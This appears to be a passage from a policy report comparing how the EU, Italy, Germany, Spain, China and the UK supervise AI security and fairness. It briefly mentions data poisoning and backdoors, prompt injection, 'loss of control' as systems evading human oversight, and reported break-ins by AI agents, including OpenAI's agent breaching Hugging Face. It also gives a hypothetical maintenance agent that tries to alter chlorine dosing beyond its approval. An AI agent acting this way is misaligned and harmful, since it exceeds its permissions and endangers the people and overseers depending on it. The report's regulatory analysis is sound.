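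The division of work is also more complicated for banks. When a bank uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, the AI Act normally makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority. Read literally, Article 52 of the Cyber Resilience Act could then make a banking supervisor responsible for the cybersecurity of a software product. Banking supervisors have experience with computer security through DORA, but mostly with how banks run their systems rather than how software companies build them.

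### When the AI Office takes over

The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act on certain systems. The Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

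The rule for companies that use their own models has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, where the financial supervisor is responsible, financial institutions.

| System | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
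| A recruitment tool that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| The bank's chatbot, built on another organisation's model | National authority |
| A credit-scoring system that a bank develops and uses | National financial supervisor |
| The motorway operator's sign reader | National authority |

This arrangement sensibly lets the Commission, which already supervises general-purpose models, examine a developer's model and the product around it together. But a product's supervisor can change when its maker changes the model it uses. If a software company replaces another developer's model with its own, responsibility for its assistant could pass from a national authority to the Commission, although customers may notice no difference.

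For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, enter the company's EU premises, copy records and require the company to keep data. It can also order changes to a system, withdraw it from the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is slow for a security weakness that attackers are already exploiting, for which the CRA gives manufacturers 24 hours to send an early warning.

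It is unclear who would enforce the CRA for the developer's recruitment tool. The AI Office would enforce Article 15 of the AI Act, but its sole competence covers only obligations under that Act, and Article 52 of the CRA, which dates from 2024, does not mention it. The AI Office might enforce the CRA too, because it has the powers of a market surveillance authority. Alternatively, the national AI authority might enforce the CRA on a system whose other requirements it may not supervise.

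The AI Office could also have difficulty passing on what it learns. Under the amended AI Act, the Office may use information from its investigations only for that act's purposes. It must share what its appointed experts find with the relevant national authorities, but those authorities might not be free to use the information in a CRA case. The idea of a single authority is therefore most in doubt for products from the largest AI developers.

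### Security duties for the most capable models

General-purpose models have their own rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce risks, report incidents and provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

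A recital gives examples of what this protection should prevent, including accidental leaks, theft of the model and ways around its safety measures. Preventing them requires different skills. A security team can keep intruders from the model's weights with access controls and isolated servers, but only people who understand the model's behaviour can judge how easily users could write prompts that bypass its restrictions.

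Nolte and colleagues note that Article 55 has no robustness requirement. A developer must protect its model against attackers but has no equivalent duty to keep it reliable when inputs are noisy or conditions have changed. The gap is narrower for severe failures, because developers must reduce systemic risks whether or not an attacker is involved. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet Article 55. Under the code, they must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would fit under loss of control or cyberattacks, though it is disputed whether the act covers a model under test.

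The code dates from July 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who sign it must test a model with the tools it would have as an agent and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. They must also give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. They are expected to state which kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to choose protections accordingly. Developers keep a good deal of discretion, since the code often calls for "appropriate" measures and lets them justify their choice. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

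According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the code does create such a presumption. A harmonised standard can create one, so it would give a developer more legal certainty than the code does.

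Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, with outside experts if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the bank rents the model behind its chatbot, a national inspector lacks access at the developer. The Commission could seek that access through its power to evaluate models, provided that the model counts as general-purpose.

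### One authority, and who does its testing

The road sign example is a good argument for one lead authority, because nobody knows at the start of an investigation whether a mark was graffiti or an attack. If separate authorities dealt with robustness and cybersecurity, each could wait for the other to establish the cause, and the operator might have to explain the same misreading twice. A single authority can start investigating the misread speed limit before it knows the cause. It can also consider the side effects of a repair, such as more misreadings of clean signs after a classifier is changed to resist stickers.

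However, a lead authority can only supervise well if its testers are skilled. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the expertise and money to supervise agents. An authority that has mainly checked lifts or toys could accept a supplier's CRA declaration because the paperwork is complete, without noticing that the supplier tested only a fixed list of old attacks. This is more serious under internal control, because the authority's inspection may be the first time anyone outside the supplier examines the system.

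The AI Office faces a similar problem. The 2026 regulation calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and it lets the Office appoint outside experts or borrow specialists from national authorities that agree to lend them. But the adequate resources it promises are subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of engineers.

Giving the whole job to cybersecurity agencies would solve only part of the problem. They could test the sticker, but they have less experience in deciding how often a sign reader may fail on dirty signs, or whether a bank's model treats applicants fairly. On balance, the EU's choice of one responsible authority with access to security specialists seems right. But that access is weak, because cooperation "as appropriate" does not guarantee that a specialist will be free to test a model when the authority needs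 it. An agreement that names testers and fixes a response time would be more useful than another general duty to cooperate.

Member states can also reduce the problem by choosing a suitable authority as supervisor. Italy, for example, has given its cybersecurity agency a central role under the AI Act. The agency already has security engineers but has to find other expertise elsewhere.

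## Cybersecurity authorities as AI supervisors in Italy and China

Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the country's general market surveillance authority for AI. It already supervised the security of important networks and ran the national incident response team, and it must now also assess AI systems that have not been attacked. China's Cyberspace Administration (CAC) has a wider remit, covering cybersecurity, personal data, generative AI services and online content.

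### How Italy divided the work

Article 20 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, named two national AI authorities. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), the ACN supervises AI systems, with powers to inspect and penalise, and is Italy's contact point for the EU, while the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the organisations that assess whether AI systems comply with the law. The law left most of the detail to the government, which supplied it in Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026. The decree took effect on 23 October and keeps the same basic division of roles, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*.

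The government explained its choices article by article in the draft it sent to parliament in July (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). Some details may have changed in the final decree.

| What needs supervising | Authority under the July draft |
|---|---|
| AI systems in general, including recruitment tools | ACN |
| Safety systems for road traffic, energy, water and digital infrastructure | ACN, which also keeps the national register of them |
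| Credit scoring by banks | Bank of Italy |
| Risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance by insurers | IVASS, the insurance supervisor |
| High-risk systems for policing, border control, courts and elections | Garante, the data protection authority |
| Organisations that assess AI systems | AgID |

If the bank is in Milan, the Bank of Italy supervises its scoring model. The ACN supervises the bank's customer chatbot, which is not high-risk, and is supposed to cooperate with the Bank of Italy on it. The ACN also supervises the program that ranks the bank's job applicants, because hiring is not a financial service. The Garante keeps its ordinary powers over the personal data in all three systems.

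The draft gives the financial authorities power only over financial institutions. If a software company supplied the bank's scoring model, the ACN would probably supervise that company while the Bank of Italy supervised the bank, so banking supervisors would not have to inspect a software developer. But if intruders altered the model's weights at the supplier, the ACN would have the supplier's training records and the Bank of Italy would have the loan records, and neither could reconstruct the fraud alone.

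The draft also lists CONSOB, which regulates securities markets. But the AI Act currently names only two high-risk uses in finance, and the draft assigns one to the Bank of Italy and the other to IVASS. CONSOB therefore seems to have nothing to supervise until the EU adds more uses.

AgID has less to do with AI systems themselves. In *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, P.Sol. describes its task as certifying who may certify. Since providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own products, many will never deal with an assessor that AgID has approved. P.Sol. also warns of overlaps between the authorities. To manage these overlaps, the government set up a coordination committee in the prime minister's office and put the enterprise ministry in charge of settling disputes over particular products.

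### What the ACN can inspect and fine

The ACN can open a case after a report of a serious incident, after a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, at another authority's request or on its own initiative. It has the powers of any EU market surveillance authority, which include demanding documents, entering premises, and obtaining product samples and reverse-engineering them. The draft also lets it make unannounced checks, remotely or on site, on tests that companies run in real-world conditions. This last power might cover an agent that a developer had put to work on the open internet, but it might not cover a laboratory test that went wrong.

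Fines for practices that the AI Act bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as ADVANT Nctm's *AI* (2026) explains. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €1.4 million. For breaches of the high-risk requirements, the limits are €15 million or 3%.

Instead of fining a company for a minor breach, the ACN can order it to fix the problem or can publish a statement naming it. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach, within the same limits. These orders suit a security fault that the company can fix in a week better than they suit a biased model, because the ACN would have to define a fair model before it could tell whether the company had complied.

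Most of these powers have little use yet because the requirements for listed high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Until then, the ACN can mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules. One ban covers software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the agency already has a question to decide that isn't about security.

### The government's reasons, and the independence objection

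The government's case for the ACN rests mainly on capacity. According to the draft from the Senato della Repubblica, the agency already has suitable departments, and the new tasks fit those it has carried out since its creation in 2021. Its budget and specialist staff have grown steadily, and it could have up to 669 posts by the end of 2026. For finance, the government instead cites the existing supervisors' knowledge of the sector.

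The figure of 669 covers all of the ACN's work, and the draft does not specify how many of those people could test a model. The decree also provides no new money. The ACN may keep the income from its fines and must spend it on AI supervision first, but fines are an unreliable way to pay for engineers, because the agency needs the engineers before it can prove a breach. Keeping the income also gives the agency a reason to prefer fines to orders, which bring in no money.

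AgID's position looks weaker. One part of the government's file cites "persistent" staff shortages to justify giving AgID its own income from fines, while another says its existing specialists can absorb the new work. Verfassungsblog's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (2025) warned a year earlier that the law could remain an aspiration without significant investment in the two agencies.

A separate objection is that both agencies are part of government. The prime minister appoints the ACN's director general and can dismiss them. The European Commission raised the problem in 2024, in its opinion C(2024)7814 on the bill. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the Commission stressed the need for full functional and operational independence, and cited the Garante as an example of the independence it meant. Parliament kept both agencies anyway. The draft decree then added another link to the government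 by leaving the rules for ACN inspections to a prime ministerial decree, though the ACN proposes the text.

A defender of the Italian choice could reply that Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but does not require them to be legally independent. The division of work also partly answers the criticism. The Garante, which the Commission held up as an example, supervises police, border and court systems, so the government's own agency does not. The financial authorities are also outside the ministries.

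This reply works for the bank's hiring program, since the prime minister has no obvious interest in how a private bank ranks applicants. But it fails for a ministry that uses AI to decide who receives welfare benefits. That use is also high-risk, and it falls to the ACN because no other authority on the list covers it. An agency answering to the prime minister would then have to decide whether to order a minister to withdraw a system that saves the government money. The final decree could have met the objection by sending public-sector systems to the Garante as well, but the Garante would have needed more staff. Garante Privacy's opinion on the draft, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), supported the plan with conditions but called the authority's current funding insufficient.

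### A biased hiring system that nobody has attacked

The bank's hiring program might learn from twenty years of the bank's own decisions to mark down applicants with career gaps. More women than men have such gaps, often because of maternity leave. As with the biased scoring model, security inspectors would find nothing wrong.

In one year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women. If it treated both groups alike, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 years. An ACN analyst could work this out in minutes, then submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap and check whether the gap lowers the score. Security specialists already test for evasion in much the same way, by changing one input and watching the output.

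After that, the analyst's training is less useful. EU equality law allows an employer to use a neutral criterion that disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The bank might argue that recent experience matters for a job in fraud detection. Someone has to decide whether that is true, whether it justifies a penalty of this size and whether the same argument applies to a receptionist. Removing the career gap from the data might not help, because the model could rely on part-time work or an older graduation date instead.

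Article 77 of the AI Act offers a way to combine the two kinds of expertise. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can see a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. An equality body could therefore ask the ACN to run the paired CVs, and could then judge the results itself. The Italian draft requires the ACN to set up cooperation with such bodies, and Garante Privacy expects to be one of them. The draft leaves the form of that cooperation to later agreements.

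Somebody also has to suspect the program. A rejected applicant can complain to the ACN, but usually knows only that the bank refused. The draft's employment rules would help a little. An employer may not leave a decision to hire, change someone's terms or dismiss them entirely to an automated process, and must explain on request how the AI affected the result. On ADVANT Nctm's strict reading, a person's signature is not enough if the program made the decision in practice. A dismissal that breaks the rule is void.

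These rules protect an employee better than an applicant. The right to an explanation belongs to "the worker", so someone the bank never hired might have to rely on the GDPR. A recruiter who interviews the program's top 20 candidates and chooses one has also made a real decision, even though the bias affected who was in the top 20. Garante Privacy suggested extending the ban on purely automated decisions to evaluations that significantly affect someone's job. That might cover a performance score but not necessarily a shortlist.

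Until December 2027, the ACN could not enforce the AI Act's high-risk requirements against the hiring program. The applicant would have to go to an employment court, an equality body or the Garante, none of which is likely to have testers like the ACN's.

### Germany and Spain

The bill that Germany's federal cabinet approved in February 2026 makes a general regulator, the Federal Network Agency, the main market surveillance authority for AI. The agency also regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The financial supervisor BaFin keeps AI in financial services, and an independent chamber inside the Network Agency handles sensitive uses such as policing and border control. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) contributes security expertise but does not lead. Germany has also picked the BSI to supervise ordinary products under the CRA, but high-risk AI systems go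 to the AI authority instead. Oddly, the BSI would therefore supervise the security of a shop's chatbot, while the Network Agency would supervise the security of a hiring program and would have to ask the BSI for help.

Spain set up a specialist AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 makes AESIA the main market surveillance authority, but leaves credit scoring to the Bank of Spain and certain biometric and border systems to the data protection authority. AESIA's security guide starts from the risks to people's rights, so the biased hiring program would be a more natural case for it than for the ACN. The independence objection applies to Spain too, because AESIA is attached to the ministry for digital transformation. AESIA also lacks an incident response team like the ACN's. Spain's national cybersecurity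 institute, INCIBE, is a separate organisation under the same ministry.

### The Chinese regulator and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that sets internet policy. It coordinates enforcement of the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It shares the work on AI with other bodies, six of which joined it in issuing the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023): the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security, and the National Radio and Television Administration.

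China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 brings AI into the country's main cybersecurity statute. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It also encourages the use of AI to protect networks. The article itself gives developers no specific duties and sets no penalty. The amendments separately raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, or about €1.2 million.

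The duties come from the interim measures. Any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before it opens to the public in mainland China. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its own service and writes a security assessment.

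2. It submits this to the CAC's provincial office, along with its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

3. The provincial office examines the service and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.

4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and filing number.

The law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also test models themselves, asking repeated rounds of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. A company that builds on a model already on file can use a simpler local registration.

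### What the Chinese standard measures

The assessment is based on the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to get its filing accepted. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. It also sets numerical thresholds.

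| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

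The last row is a sensible addition because, without it, a company could pass by making the chatbot refuse anything difficult. The questions the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the company can't block those subjects entirely.

A Chinese company knows before it files what result it needs, while Article 15 of the AI Act sets no target as concrete. But the Chinese figures measure content much better than security. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Because the questions come from a prepared list, passing is also weak evidence that the model can resist attackers who adapt.

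The data check would almost certainly miss poisoning too. In the 250-document experiment, the largest model was trained on the equivalent of 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including even one poisoned document. Even then, the data would pass, because the threshold allows 160 bad items. The software check would cover about 25 of the 250 documents, but it uses a keyword list designed to find banned content, not poisoning.

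The bank's hiring program would also fall outside this process if the bank were in Shanghai, because the interim measures do not apply to tools that a company does not offer to the public. The standard's questions on discrimination would not have caught the problem either, since they test whether a chatbot writes something prejudiced, not whether a ranking program shortlists fewer women. The CAC could still act under the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and lets people refuse some decisions made by a machine alone. On paper, this gives the CAC a firmer basis for taking up the case than a pure cybersecurity agency would have. Labour authorities and courts enforce the separate ban on discrimination in hiring.

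Further legislation may change the division of work. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards that broad could cover models in development and tools used inside companies, neither of which the filing system covers. But the government had listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 without passing one. The announcement came from the planning agency, which is a small sign that the CAC may have to share any new powers.

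### What each country gains and gives up

| Country | Lead authority for AI | Where the security specialists are | What the lead authority has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ACN | In the same agency | Expertise in discrimination and employment |
| Germany (2026 bill) | Federal Network Agency | BSI | Security testing |
| Spain (2025 draft law) | AESIA | INCIBE and other bodies | Incident response |
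| China | CAC | In the CAC and the ministry of public security | A check by a body outside the government and the party |

In China, the CAC is supposed to see a large public chatbot's test results before launch, whereas most listed high-risk systems in the EU need no outside check. The CAC can also deal with a leak of personal data, a security flaw and a banned answer from the same chatbot without waiting for another regulator. The drawback is that one process serves both security and censorship. A developer with limited time will work hardest on the questions most likely to block its filing, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden political answers may still follow instructions hidden in an e-mail. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the CAC rejected a service because it was insecure or politically inconvenient.

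Italy concentrates less power in one agency than China does. The ACN does not control online content, and the Garante and the courts can act against the bank whatever the ACN decides. The main benefit of Italy's arrangement is information, because the ACN receives reports of attacks on important networks under the NIS2 directive and will also receive reports of serious AI incidents when that duty takes practical effect. If someone tampers with a hospital's diagnostic model, the agency could connect the break-in with the wrong diagnoses that followed. In Germany, the BSI might know about the break-in and the Network Agency about the wrong diagnoses.

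Germany and Spain therefore rely on their AI authorities to ask for help with security, while Italy relies on its security agency to ask for help with fairness. The need for help is probably easier to overlook in Italy. A regulator that can't test a model will soon notice, but an inspector who doesn't think to ask about career gaps can finish reviewing the hiring program without realizing that anything was missed.

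## The United Kingdom's security code and resilience bill

The United Kingdom has no general AI law or regulator. It has a voluntary security code for AI, an institute that tests the most capable models without any legal right to see them, and a dozen regulators that oversee the security of essential services. In October 2026, ministers began using a cybersecurity bill to fill some of the gaps.

### From a British code to a European standard

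The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It wrote a separate code for AI because AI differs from other software, for example in its exposure to data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed the code with the NCSC. According to DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the plan from the start was to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard.

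ETSI completed a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and published a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. A specification needs only the approval of an ETSI committee, while a European standard also goes through public consultation and a vote by national standards bodies. Estonia and Slovenia had adopted the European standard as a national standard by early January. EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, lists no EU law linked to the standard, so companies that follow it gain no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

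DSIT had promised to update the British code to match ETSI's version. The new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*), so that job now belongs to another department.

The standard has thirteen principles covering five phases of an AI system's life. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, the principles break down into 72 items that a company can track.

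| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks<br>2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
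| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The standard treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, so a company could follow all thirteen principles and still use a hiring program that marks down women for career gaps.

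### Three principles applied to the bank

Principle 5, on assets, is mostly ordinary security. The bank lists its assets, controls who can change them and keeps backups so it can restore a known good state after an attack. For the customer chatbot, the list has to include the weights, the fine-tuning examples and the standing instructions, which a conventional inventory might leave out.

Restoring the chatbot is harder than listing its parts. If criminals lock the bank's servers, restoring the previous day's backup will probably be enough. But if a contractor added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data in March and nobody noticed until June, the bank has to work out which version came before the poisoning. If the downloaded model already contained a backdoor, the bank never had a clean version to restore.

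Under Principle 11, developers are supposed to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. The bank can patch the chatbot's login page overnight, but a new version of the model may fix one weakness and introduce another. Retesting is therefore sensible, although the old weakness remains open during the tests. Companies also have to decide which updates count as major, since even a change of settings can make a model much easier to attack.

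Wiping old disks, part of principle 13, is routine, but a certificate that a disk is blank does not cover models trained on the deleted data. A model can retain traces of its training data, and an attacker can sometimes work out from its answers whose records it was trained on. When the bank closes a loan product and deletes the customers' files, it also has to decide what to do with the scoring model trained on them, any later model derived from it and any copy held by a supplier.

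### How a voluntary standard can become binding

No authority can fine a company merely for ignoring EN 304 223, but a customer can write the standard into a contract. In October 2025 the government asked the chief executives of Britain's 350 largest listed companies to require Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, in their supply chains, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. A similar request for EN 304 223 could get many AI suppliers to follow the standard without a new law.

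Contracts are a limited form of supervision. If the chatbot's supplier breaks its promise, the bank can sue or leave, but a customer whose balance has leaked usually can't enforce the bank's contract. The bank would also have little bargaining power with a developer like OpenAI or Google.

The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give standards more legal weight. Under the proposal, by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, a company that met a designated standard would be presumed to have met the matching legal duty, much as with the EU's harmonised standards. Ministers would have to designate ISO/IEC 27001 and the stricter version of Cyber Essentials, and could add others, such as EN 304 223. A regulator could rebut the presumption on reasonable grounds.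 This power would matter for AI because a company might claim to have tested its model after trying only a fixed list of old attacks.

A court could also treat the standard as evidence of reasonable practice in a negligence case. It would be less useful against vendors that only sell models or components, because they fall under other guidelines (Jackson, 2025, *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI*). The standard is also not meant for academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them. This exclusion looks narrower than the AI Act's research exemption, since a commercial developer's prototype is not academic work.

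### The British bodies and their powers

| Body | Work on AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advises on security and helps with serious attacks | None as a regulator |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests the most capable models | None; developers give access by agreement |
| Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervise banks, including their use of AI | Can investigate and penalise the firms they regulate |
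| Regulators of essential services | Enforce network security rules in sectors such as energy, health and water | Can inspect and penalise the organisations covered |
| Information Commission | Enforces data protection law and supervises the security of some digital services | Can investigate and fine |

If the bank is in London, the financial regulators supervise its scoring model and chatbot. The NCSC could help after a break-in, and AISI might already have tested the model behind the chatbot, but neither could order the bank to change anything. An applicant challenging the biased hiring program would have to rely mainly on equality law and an employment tribunal.

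ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* counts twelve regulators under the network security rules. Another amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* papers, would replace them with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Before the office took on any work, the Secretary of State would have to tell Parliament how the office would keep expertise in each sector, which is the main advantage of the present arrangement. The office would still be a security regulator, with no general responsibility for AI.

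### Whether the AI Security Institute should have powers

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but its lack of powers became a practical problem in 2026. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from seeing the latest models. By 12 October AISI was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) attributes this to talks with developers and the US government, some of them at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland.

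Lord Clement-Jones's amendments also refer to a new clause giving AISI "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Such powers are easy to argue for, because a safety test that depends on the goodwill of the company and its government can stop at any time. Narayan partly agrees and has told Parliament that Britain can't rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models.

A British inspection power would probably not have overcome the American block, though, because the models and the people who run them were mostly in the United States. Such a power might also make developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. They can show the institute an unfinished model and discuss its faults partly because AISI can't punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

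One solution would be to give AISI a right to test models and leave penalties to another regulator. The right would be easiest to enforce for models that companies want to sell to British hospitals or power stations, because the government could keep untested models out of those markets.

### The bill before October

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which Britain based on an EU directive. The regulations cover services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. The bill would add large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large providers of outsourced IT. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers". Banks would remain largely outside the regulations because financial regulators have their own rules.

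The bill would also widen the duty to report. Operators of essential services currently have 72 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt their service. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that incidents capable of having a significant impact would also count. Companies would have to give a first warning within 24 hours.

In February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed that the bill's reporting rules should take account of new kinds of failure in machine learning systems, including failures caught in time (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). The bill did not pass before the parliamentary session ended in April, and the government carried it over to the next. When the House of Lords debated it on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced its break-in, members were still complaining of an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse (2026), in *UK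 cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

### The October amendments

On 12 October, after the break-ins by AI agents, Narayan announced that the government was considering changes to the bill. The changes concerned how organisations should identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others learn from them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds loss of control, which it describes as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Separately, the NCSC, AISI and the digital ministry began planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

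The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and penalise those that refuse.

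Smith argues that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. This is possible, but a regulator would first have to designate the developer. The argument would be weaker for a developer that only publishes weights for anyone to download, since it may have no dealings with the energy company.

Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no general AI law, so the 7% is weak evidence of what the new clause would add. The complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the Lords were due to debate the clause on 26 October, only a week after the government tabled it. That debate was at report stage, the last stage for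 substantial changes in that house. Parliament can normally accept or reject the later regulations but not amend them.

### Which companies and which incidents

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance, and the agent tries to change the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The control system blocks the change because it needs an engineer's approval. Under the 2018 regulations, the company has nothing to report because the water supply was not disrupted. Under the bill's wider test, the company would have to decide whether the event could have had a significant impact, and might reasonably conclude that it could not, because the safeguard worked.

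A specific duty to report near misses could cover this case. But agents often request files or tools they are not allowed to use, and a rule that covered every refusal would overwhelm the regulator with reports. The regulations would need a reporting threshold based on what the agent would have done if nothing had stopped it.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that a reporting regime would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" AI and how it defines an incident. A regime limited to frontier AI could miss the water company's agent, which might run on a small, cheap model well below any frontier threshold and could still change the chlorine level. A threshold makes more sense for duties on developers than for duties on the organisations that use their models.

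The choice of which organisations to cover matters just as much. A duty that covered only essential services would have missed the Hugging Face breach, in which neither the victim nor the developer ran such a service. Reports from both the victim and the developer would also be more useful than reports from one alone, since the victim may not know whose agent was involved.

Baker also wants companies to monitor what agents do as they run. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this, but the Medicare breach supports the case for monitoring. OpenAI did not notice at the time what its agent had done, so a 24-hour deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have helped.

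Computer Weekly reported on an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers a later call by peers for similar emergency powers. Such powers would do little about a model running outside the UK, for example in California.

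A less drastic government amendment might work better in that case. Under its "vendor-related directions", ministers could order an essential service provider to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's product on national security grounds, even if the supplier is abroad. Under such an order, the water company would have to disconnect the agent, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

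### AI as a question of operational resilience

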